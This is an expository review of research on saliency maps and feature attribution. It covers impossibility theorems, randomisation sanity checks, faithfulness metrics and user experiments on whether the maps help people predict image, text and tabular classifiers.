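The wolf example gave the person only two rules to choose between. A neural network could follow any of a vast number of rules, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how much harder this makes the choice. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in the model's output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

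Suppose a model's only input feature is the brightness of a patch, and its score for "wolf" is 0.1 when the patch is black and 0.9 at the patch's actual brightness. Completeness requires Integrated Gradients to give the patch $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. In one such model, the score may still be rising as the patch reaches its actual brightness. In another, it may have peaked at a slightly darker shade and already be falling. The patch gets 0.8 in both models, so the map doesn't show whether making it brighter would raise or lower the score.

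The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, and call them the first and second behaviour. Someone tries to tell from the attribution scores alone which of the two a model has. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising the second behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity is the same for the first. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

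Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the reference includes values outside this neighbourhood, and that the family of models is flexible enough to bend there, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Under these assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the input and attribution score.

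This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every map of every model is useless, and it doesn't apply to someone who has already ruled out most models on other grounds. Linear models are also an exception, as is the plain gradient when the question is about a sufficiently small change. But the problem also occurs in models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the reference, the attribution at $x = 1$ had the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases.

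They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a person looking at a heatmap sees whole regions, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

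Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly, much like showing the classifier a husky on snow. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in a feature, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with probability at least

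$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries give a probability of 92%. But the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing ten pixels together, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, takes about 20,000 tries for a probability above 90%.

### Simple models and equally good models

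*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the combinations of answers the model could give to other inputs, for a person who has already seen its answer to this one. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have a given value and slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size.

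Both become informative once the model is known to be simple enough. If the slope at an input is 2 and changes by at most 1 per unit, then moving 0.5 units in that direction must raise the output by at least

$$2 \times 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.875$$

Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the output could fall instead. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. Their framework also treats every model as either possible or impossible, but someone who merely thinks simple models are more likely can still learn something from a map, as in the wolf example.

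*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that some features tend to occur together. Suppose snow and pale light appear in the same photographs. Training the classifier twice may give two equally accurate models, one relying more on the snow and the other on the light. A faithful ranking of the two features must then differ between the models, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves them unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof. A map can still be faithful to the model it was made for, but it is a poor guide to what the next version will use.

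### Randomisation checks

A map can distinguish between rules only if it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Then they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise its training images but learns nothing that helps it label new ones. A method that shows what a network has learned should produce different maps in each comparison.

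Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

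The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers displayed the scores. The outline of a photographed bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the reference. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but a display of absolute values hides this change.

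Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for a trained network but both objects for an untrained one. It passed the check in these tasks, as plain gradients did.

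Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but doubt that the check is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that left gradients unmodified during backpropagation produced different maps when the weights were randomised. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is right, because a program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass by producing different noise for different weights. Even so, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Adebayo and colleagues had offered the checks only as a way to rule methods out for particular purposes.

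### Deletion, insertion and known regions

Researchers often measure faithfulness directly with deletion scores. A program removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first, usually by turning them black, and records the model's score for the class after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the map. Suppose the score for "wolf" starts at 0.95. If it falls to 0.40 and then 0.10 with one map, the average is 0.48. If it falls to 0.90 and then 0.30 with another, the average is 0.72, so the first map is better. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better.

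Both scores have the same weakness as occlusion, since the model's score may drop because of the black holes themselves. One remedy, remove-and-retrain, removes the pixels from the training images too and trains a new model on them. The holes are then no longer unfamiliar, but the map was supposed to explain the original model. Baer and colleagues list further problems: the results depend on how the program alters the pixels, they differ between classes, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same map. Redundancy is also a problem, because removing one of two interchangeable patches of snow doesn't change the model's score, even when the map is right about both.

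Localisation scores compare the map with a region that the experimenter believes to be decisive, such as the outline of the animal, so nothing has to be removed from the image. But if the classifier relies on snow instead, an accurate map will score badly. Experimenters can build artificial images in which only one region predicts the label, though Baer and colleagues note that even then, high accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the intended feature.

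Deletion and insertion also test only the question "why this class?". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes four new scores, one of which tracks the gap between two classes as the most important regions are removed. The paper compared ten methods on three image datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the paper's authors had helped to develop, came first on all the new scores and on deletion, but only third on an older contrastive score. All the methods scored much lower at explaining why the model chose a class over closely related ones than at explaining why it chose one broad group over another. The formulas differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the authors think the scores were lower because related classes share many features. This is a milder form of the problem of two rules that use the same region.

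None of these scores involves people, and whether a more faithful map gives them a better understanding is a separate question.

### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree about the same answer. If one map highlights the snow and another the animal, and the two methods are equally reliable and err independently, the person in the wolf example is back at 50% on whether the model relied on the snow. Both methods may be right, since they measure different things, but that helps only people who know what each one measures. Someone who sees only one map can't tell whether another method would have marked a different region.

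It also gives whoever supplies the map some freedom to choose a flattering one. Günther and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated explanations, or built models whose explanations always looked harmless. A map that would look harmless under any rule has a ratio of 1, so it should not change what anyone believes.

### Changing the model instead of the method

If maps of simple, smooth models are more informative, developers could try to train such models. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it and so makes it less sensitive to small changes. The gradient maps became more concentrated. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, their concentration rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on an index from 0 to 1. The maps also changed less when the researchers added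 noise to the image.

But the maps became less stable by another measure. Bhusal and colleagues measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the model's output scores, and this rose from 11.0 to 13.1 (lower is better). Blurring the network's internal grids during training brought it down to 11.8, and the maps stayed almost as concentrated and did no worse on a removal-based faithfulness score.

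The cleaner maps also come from different, less accurate models. On ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, the normally trained classifier was right 96% of the time, the adversarially trained one 71% and the one with blurring 67%.

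## Experiments on predicting image classifiers

To test whether saliency maps help in practice, researchers have asked people to predict an image model's output, some with maps and some without. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used the convolutional networks of that time. Maps helped a lot in some experiments, made no measurable difference in others, and made people's predictions worse in one.

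### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran the largest experiment, recruiting 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person was in only one group. The analysis of the three tasks covers 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 in each group for each task.

The experiment had three rounds. In each, people studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The answer-only group saw nothing else. Six groups also saw a map for each studied image, each group from a different attribution method, and an eighth group saw placebo maps. Nobody saw maps for the new images, so a map couldn't reveal an answer.

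In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, a test case that the inventors of LIME introduced in 2016. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, so people had to notice finer features such as the veins or edges. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Since people already know something about these animals, the researchers chose animal photographs so that the classifier had labelled only half of them correctly. A person who simply named the animal would have predicted the classifier's answer correctly half the time.

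For Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, the Utility score (accuracy with maps divided by accuracy with answers alone) after the third round, and 15 training images in all, is

$$\text{Utility-15} = \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34$$

The ratios for the first two rounds were 1.39 and 1.29, and the overall score, which combines all three, is also 1.34. The table shows accuracy in round three, with overall Utility in brackets. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than the answers alone.

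| Shown with the training images | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Answer and placebo map | 61.4% (0.95) | 80.2% (1.02) | 48.5% (0.94) |
| Answer and gradient map | 73.3% (1.06) | 82.4% (1.13)* | 58.2% (1.00) |
| Answer and gradient × input | 67.9% (1.06) | 79.5% (1.05) | 62.6% (0.95) |
| Answer and Integrated Gradients | 73.2% (1.15) | 85.3% (1.11)* | 58.3% (0.98) |
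| Answer and SmoothGrad | 78.0% (1.20)* | 86.3% (1.13)* | 61.4% (0.93) |
| Answer and occlusion | 78.1% (1.22)* | 82.9% (1.10) | 55.1% (0.92) |
| Answer and Grad-CAM | 84.1% (1.34)* | 82.4% (1.10) | 54.1% (0.90) |

On wolves and huskies, the Grad-CAM group finished 21 percentage points ahead of people who had studied the same kind of answers without maps. After five training images, the Grad-CAM group already scored 77.6%, compared with 55.7% for the answer-only group.

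The gains with the leaves were smaller, partly because the answer-only group already reached 78.6% in the last round, so even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of only 1.27. This makes Utility scores hard to compare between tasks. Comparing the number of mistakes is somewhat fairer. In round three, the Grad-CAM group made 57% fewer mistakes than the answer-only group on wolves and huskies, and the SmoothGrad group made 36% fewer on leaves.

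The ranking of the methods also changed. Plain gradients were among the least useful for wolves and huskies but tied for first place for leaves. Grad-CAM ranked first for wolves and huskies, but its gain for leaves wasn't significant. Perhaps its coarse blobs are precise enough to pick out a snowy background but too blurry to pick out the veins of a leaf.

No saliency method helped with the foxes. Each group gave about 630 test answers over the three rounds, so chance could easily separate two groups by 5 points, and the experiment may have missed a small benefit. But the results don't suggest one, since five of the six groups that saw maps averaged below the group that saw only the model's answers.

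Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo group's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the placebo group did slightly better than the answer-only group on leaves, and its low score on foxes comes mostly from the last round. But since the placebo maps didn't clearly help in any task, the gains with real maps must have come from what those maps showed.

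The maps seem to have failed for the foxes because the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. The fox maps were no less faithful than the others by deletion scores, and no more complicated, judging by how well a computer could compress them. The researchers measured the regions' similarity with LPIPS, a program whose ratings agree well with people's, and found that the more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. This fits the idea that maps show where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

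But the correlation is inconclusive, because it rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. The answer-only group learned nothing lasting about the foxes either, so the classifier's mistakes on them may have followed no rule that anyone could find in 15 photographs.

### Cats and horses

A smaller experiment found less benefit from saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar ones from the training data: six in which the classifier had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but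 not for the photograph they were asked about. The comparison group saw no maps, but knew the classifier's answers for the examples and which of them were wrong.

People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%. If maps made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 4.5% of such experiments, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The gain is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Bar charts of the classifier's scores, which half of each group also saw, made no significant difference.

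Both groups also did poorly compared with always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. The participants couldn't have known this, but they evidently didn't learn much from their examples about when the classifier would report the animal.

Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false ones and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The maps may have been of little use for the misses in particular. When the classifier fails to find a horse, the map has little evidence for "horse" to highlight, so it is nearly blank and doesn't show what was missing.

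The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When the researchers asked which features the classifier responded to, 83.9% of the features the map group named were things a map can mark, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% in the other group. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. It isn't clear that focusing on features a map can mark helped the map group, because contrast and lighting can also affect a classifier. A map can't mark these properties of the whole picture, and people who concentrate on the red patches may forget about them.

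### When answers are enough

In two other experiments, people learned from the answers and the maps added nothing measurable.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of their 280 participants got one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others tried to pick its exact answer from a list. In the answer-only groups, people saw what the model had done after each guess. This feedback stopped after 50 photographs, and the next 50 were the test.

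People who received feedback picked the model's exact answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for people who received none. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have been right 31.4% of the time, so the people who received feedback had learned more than which answer was most common. In the other task, feedback raised accuracy from 62.7% to about 75.8%.

Other groups saw Grad-CAM maps, maps of the model's attention, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. None of these significantly improved people's predictions when added to the feedback, whether people saw them throughout or only during training. Without feedback, they didn't significantly improve predictions either, even though the comparison group had no help at all.

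The model's habits may explain this result. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. People can quickly notice these habits in a list of answers, but saliency maps of the photographs don't show them.

The 280 people were divided among two tasks and many conditions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The maps may also have contained information that people couldn't use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether the model would be right. The networks were correct 65% of the time when given the question and ordinary image features, and 73% when given the question and the Grad-CAM map. But they learned from thousands of examples, while people had only 50. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns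 in the maps that weren't there.

The other experiment, in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used Yolo-v5s, a program that finds vehicles in street scenes and draws a box around each. Sixty-eight people predicted its behaviour before and after training on 32 images. During training, everyone saw coloured boxes for the vehicles the program had found, those it had missed and the things it had mistaken for vehicles. Half could also switch to a view with saliency maps. The tests included no maps. In one, people marked what the program would detect, and in another, they judged whether covering part of a vehicle with noise would change the program's output.

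Both groups got better at predicting the false detections and the effect of the noise, but the map group improved no more than the other (p = 0.845 and 0.713 for the difference in improvement). Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the program would miss. With 34 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a small effect, but there is no sign of one in the results.

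Qi and colleagues also recorded where people looked and mapped the eye movements for each image. When they deleted the most-viewed parts first, the program's confidence fell about as fast as when they started with the parts that the real saliency map ranked highest. This suggests that the maps added little because people were already looking at the parts of the vehicle that mattered to the program.

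### Predicting a model without having seen its answers

In the experiment where saliency maps made people's predictions worse, neither group had any of the model's answers to learn from. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 Mechanical Turk workers photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly and asked them to pick its wrong label from five options, the other four being random classes. The comparison group saw the photograph and its correct label, and knew that the classifier had chosen something else. The map group also saw five maps of the photograph, made with three attribution methods.

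In a first experiment, people who saw saliency maps identified the classifier's wrong label 73% of the time, compared with 81% for people who didn't. However, the two groups saw different photographs, and most of the workers were in both groups. A second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both groups, and no worker was in both. People with maps still did worse, at 63% compared with 73%.

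| Cause of the classifier's error | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The categories are based on the researchers' own judgement, and only the differences for lookalikes and backgrounds are significant. For lookalikes, people can guess well without a map by using common sense. If the photograph shows a wolf and the options are "husky" and four unrelated objects, almost anyone will choose "husky". Seeing five maps may have led people to look for a more complicated reason.

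The result for backgrounds is more surprising, because maps helped so much with backgrounds in the wolf experiment. One of the photographs here showed a bathroom with no curtain, which the classifier had labelled "shower curtain". But Colin and colleagues let people watch one classifier repeat one mistake. In this experiment, every photograph could involve different classes out of 1,000, and people never found out whether they had guessed correctly, so they had little opportunity to learn what a highlighted background meant. There were also only 18 photographs of this kind.

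People who know nothing about a model tend to assume that it classifies images as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) called this belief projection and studied it with 631 people in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. Each person saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two classes a "robot", an image classifier, had chosen. The robot was wrong on 100 of the photographs. The comparison group saw the photographs and the names of the two classes, but never the robot's answers.

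The comparison group correctly predicted the robot's answer for 85.3% of the photographs the robot labelled correctly and 32.5% of those it labelled incorrectly. The difference was larger for familiar classes, where people were more certain of the right answer. Another group saw a saliency map of the photograph and four example photographs with their own maps. This group's predictions were correct 78.9% of the time when the robot was right and 44.0% when the robot was wrong. Overall, 55.0% of its predictions were correct, compared with 49.8% for the comparison group.

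Since this group saw both maps and examples, its lead can't be attributed to maps alone. Yang and colleagues therefore compared all 15 conditions, some with maps and some without. Maps raised the odds of a participant predicting correctly by about 50% when the robot was wrong, and lowered them by about 40% when it was right.

The full explanations raised participants' accuracy by 11.4 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when the model was right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 67% of the time. For a model that is right on 90% of photographs, the same rates would give participants an accuracy of 75% with explanations and 80% without.

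Part of the effect seems to be that explanations made people doubt the robot more in general. People with explanations chose the photograph's true class less often whether the robot was right or wrong, though the drop was larger when it was wrong. The map may also have revealed some of the robot's answers. In one photograph of a barn, which the robot had called a flagpole, the map emphasised the weathervane over the building. Someone choosing between "barn" and "flagpole" could guess "flagpole" from the map without learning anything about the next photograph.

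### Maps that give away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to measure how much a saliency map could help at best in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. Their 43 participants all had experience with machine learning. In the first task, two classifiers were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had been trained on wrong labels and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 photographs with both classifiers' answers and confidence, then judged which classifier was more likely to be right on each of 12 new photographs.

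In the second task, a counterfactual simulation, participants saw a classifier's answer to a photograph and predicted whether the answer would change if a large rectangle of the photograph were blurred. They had first studied 32 pairs of original and blurred photographs with the classifier's answers to both. In both tasks, the comparison group saw the same answers as everyone else but no maps.

Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers used "oracle" maps, which they drew themselves according to simple rules. In the first task, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the classifier had reported a train or bus, and some other object otherwise. The difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the right choice. In the second task, the oracle map highlighted the vehicle after a "yes" and showed randomly scattered blotches after a "no", to suggest that blurring any one place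 would not change the answer.

| Maps | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

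No group differed significantly from the one without maps after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But each group had only about six people, and each figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain, such as the 12 points for SmoothGrad in the first task.

People who saw the oracle maps still chose the wrong classifier a quarter of the time, even though the maps contained the answer. They interpreted the maps in widely different ways. To use a saliency map, people therefore need to know what the highlighting means, and even experience with machine learning didn't guarantee that they did.

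When participants described the classifiers, the maps seemed to help in the first task and hurt in the second. In the first task, 42% of those with oracle maps mentioned how the classifiers handled cars and similar vehicles, compared with 17% of those without maps. In the second task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring did not change a "no" answer, compared with 33% of people with oracle maps and 13% of people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. One person in the Grad-CAM group thought instead that the classifier had trouble with vehicles seen at certain angles. The maps seem to have drawn attention to the details of single photographs and away from a simple pattern across all of them.

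### When location identifies the rule

Maps seem to help more when a location in the image can teach people what the task requires them to learn. With wolves and huskies, the possible rules involve different places, the animal or the background, so a red patch on the snow is almost enough to show which rule the model uses. With leaves, a map can direct people to the veins or the edge, where they can look for the difference themselves. With the foxes, knowing where to look may not be enough, because the same regions look much alike in both species. A map can't show a habit of answering "no" to a question about rain, because the habit doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph. And if people already expect a vehicle detector to rely on the vehicle, a map that highlights the vehicle will hardly change their minds.

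The experiments also differ in what the comparison group saw and in whether maps were visible during the test.

| Experiment | What the comparison group saw | Maps on test images | Effect of adding maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, wolves and leaves | Images with the model's answers | No | Better with three of six methods in each task |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Images with the model's answers | No | No significant difference |
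| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Images with the model's answers, marked right or wrong | No | Slightly better |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Feedback on the model's behaviour after each guess | In some groups | No significant difference |
| Qi and colleagues | Images with the model's detections, marked right or wrong | No | No significant difference |
| Im and colleagues | Images with the models' answers | In some groups | No significant difference |
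| Shen and Huang | The image and its correct label | Yes | Worse |
| Yang and colleagues | The image and two class names | Yes | Better on the model's errors, worse otherwise |

Leakage can't explain the gains over answer-only groups, because people couldn't see the maps during the test in either experiment that found such gains. The number of answers people see probably matters too. They had 15 examples to study in the wolf experiment and 50 in the one with questions about photographs. If the answer-only group had seen 50 photographs of wolves and huskies, half of them labelled wrongly, more people might have noticed the snow. A map would then mainly save time, which is still useful to someone who can't look at many examples.

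### New map methods in 2026

Two papers from 2026 on new kinds of maps include a small user study, but neither study has an answer-only group.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) introduces IsoPartFormer, a classifier based on a vision transformer. Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition. IsoPartFormer divides a bird into parts, scores each separately and shows how much each contributed. In a pilot study, 33 people saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different species, with the species names hidden. They picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. Their choice matched the classifier's answer 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing.

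The researchers report these figures as simulatability, but participants were trying to identify the bird, not predict the classifier's answer. The explanations also came from different classifiers, which may account for some of the difference. Grad-CAM did best in another task, in which people judged from a single explanation whether the hidden prediction was correct. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect predictions) was 64.6%, against 53.4% for IsoPartFormer. The study therefore offers some evidence about which explanations people find easier to use for a particular task, but not about whether any of them is better than seeing the classifier's answer alone.

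*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that saliency maps don't show what mattered. Its method divides a map into named features, such as a bird's yellow beak. In a study, 58 people saw photographs with one feature highlighted and tried to pick the matching feature from five candidates, each illustrated with example images. They chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% with two older methods that also explain by features.

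So people can recognise what ConEx highlights more easily than what the older methods highlight. But nobody in the study predicted a classifier's answers, and no group saw ordinary saliency maps. The 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues did measure prediction, but all its groups saw highlighting. None of these studies has tested whether a label such as "pointed ears" would help people where ordinary maps failed, as with the two foxes.

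## Experiments on predicting text and tabular models

A saliency map of a photograph shows which regions affected the model's answer, but not what in those regions mattered. This is less of a problem with tables and text, because a column already has a name, such as "age", and a highlighted word is easy to read. If missing names were the main obstacle with the foxes, maps should help people more with tables and text. They do seem to help more with tables, but highlighting words in individual texts has helped people very little.

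### The same examples, without and with explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Others predicted the outputs of one that used a table of personal details to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student received one of five kinds of explanation. The researchers excluded three students and tested ten others a second time with different data and a different explanation, which gave them 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

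Forward simulation had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and the correct labels, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new inputs again, still without explanations for those inputs.

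In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, its correct label and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an edited version of the input. They then did this again with an explanation of the original answer. In both tests, the first round showed the model's answers and the correct labels but no explanations, so each student's predictions with and without explanations could be compared.

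With LIME, students saw an ordinary saliency map, written as a list of five words or columns with their weights. With Anchor, they saw a rule, and the model nearly always gives the same answer when an input fits that rule. With the decision-boundary method, they saw a series of small edits that changes the answer, and with the prototype method, they saw a similar known case along with importance scores. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first round to the second, in percentage points, with both tests pooled.

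| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (p = .834) | +11.25 (p = .014) |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 |

Before they saw any explanations, students averaged 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the income table. LIME's gain on the table is the only significant one, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. It is also the best of ten results, and a standard Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would raise the p-value to .14. The researchers aimed for only three complete tests of most combinations, so the estimate comes from a handful of people. When they grouped the results by type of test instead of type of data, LIME's gains were 5.7 points for forward simulation and 5.3 for counterfactual simulation, and neither was significant.

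The difference between tables and text is uncertain too. LIME's gain was about 10 points larger on the table than on the reviews, but the margin of error for that difference is roughly 13 points.

Two test items illustrate when word weights help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edited sentence replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the two positive words, so a reader could work out that the answer would stay positive. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six responses were right, up from three of six. In the other item, the model rated a "bittersweet film" as positive, and LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04. The edited version changed three of those words and the model's answer flipped to negative, which readers could not have predicted from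 such small weights. Across all explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

### Four design rules

The study has had more influence through its design than through its results. Hase and Bansal combined four rules that no earlier study had followed together:

1. Explain some inputs and test people on others, so that an explanation can't give away the answer being tested.
2. Compare people's predictions with their predictions after seeing the same examples unexplained.
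3. Include as many inputs that the model gets wrong as inputs that it gets right. The income model was right 83% of the time, so on ordinary data a person could score 83% just by knowing the correct labels.
4. Make people predict every input. If they can skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs will look better than it is.

The weak point of the design is its fixed order. By the second round, students had studied every example twice and had already thought about every test input once. Hase and Bansal wrote that any improvement could come only from the explanations. They checked whether students with low first scores had drifted back towards the average, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that students improved through practice.

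The other explanations give a rough estimate of the effect of practice. On the income table, the four groups other than the LIME-only group improved by 3.1 points on average. If all of that was practice, the LIME-only group still gained about 8 points more than practice would explain. On the film reviews, students hardly improved even after seeing everything a second time, which strengthens the evidence that the explanations didn't help.

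### Separate groups and simpler tables

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) avoided the problem in *CoAX* by giving each explanation to a different group. They recruited 335 people online to predict the answers of models that judged wine quality, income or forest type from tables with only five columns. In each of two sessions, people worked through ten training cases, where they guessed the model's answer and then saw it. The comparison group saw only the answers, without any explanation. A second group also saw a bar for each column showing how strongly that column supported the model's answer, and a third saw bars that pointed for or against the answer. LIME or SHAP supplied the values for the bars.

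People who had trained with either kind of bar chart predicted the models better than the answer-only group, even in test rounds without charts, so they must have learned something from the charts that they could apply to new cases. Which differences were significant varied between the three datasets, but the general result was the same.

This is better evidence for saliency maps on tabular data than the 2020 LIME result, though two features of the experiment favoured the charts. People with charts guessed twice in each training case, before and after seeing the chart, so they spent more effort on the same ten cases. The researchers also turned away 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the result describes people who understood the display.

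In other test rounds the charts stayed on screen, and people with two-directional bars did best. That score is weaker evidence of understanding, because anyone can add up the bars for and against an answer and see which side wins. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred from people's answers which strategy each person had probably used. With the two-directional bars in view, everyone whose answers weren't random added them up. Once the charts were gone, only 32–65% still estimated the sum from memory, depending on the dataset. The rest went back to watching a few columns, as the answer-only group did.

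### Editing hotel reviews

Text models use thousands of words, and remembering what each one does is much harder. Arora and colleagues therefore let 173 participants experiment with classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task. A logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, reached 87.8% accuracy, and a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 89.8%.

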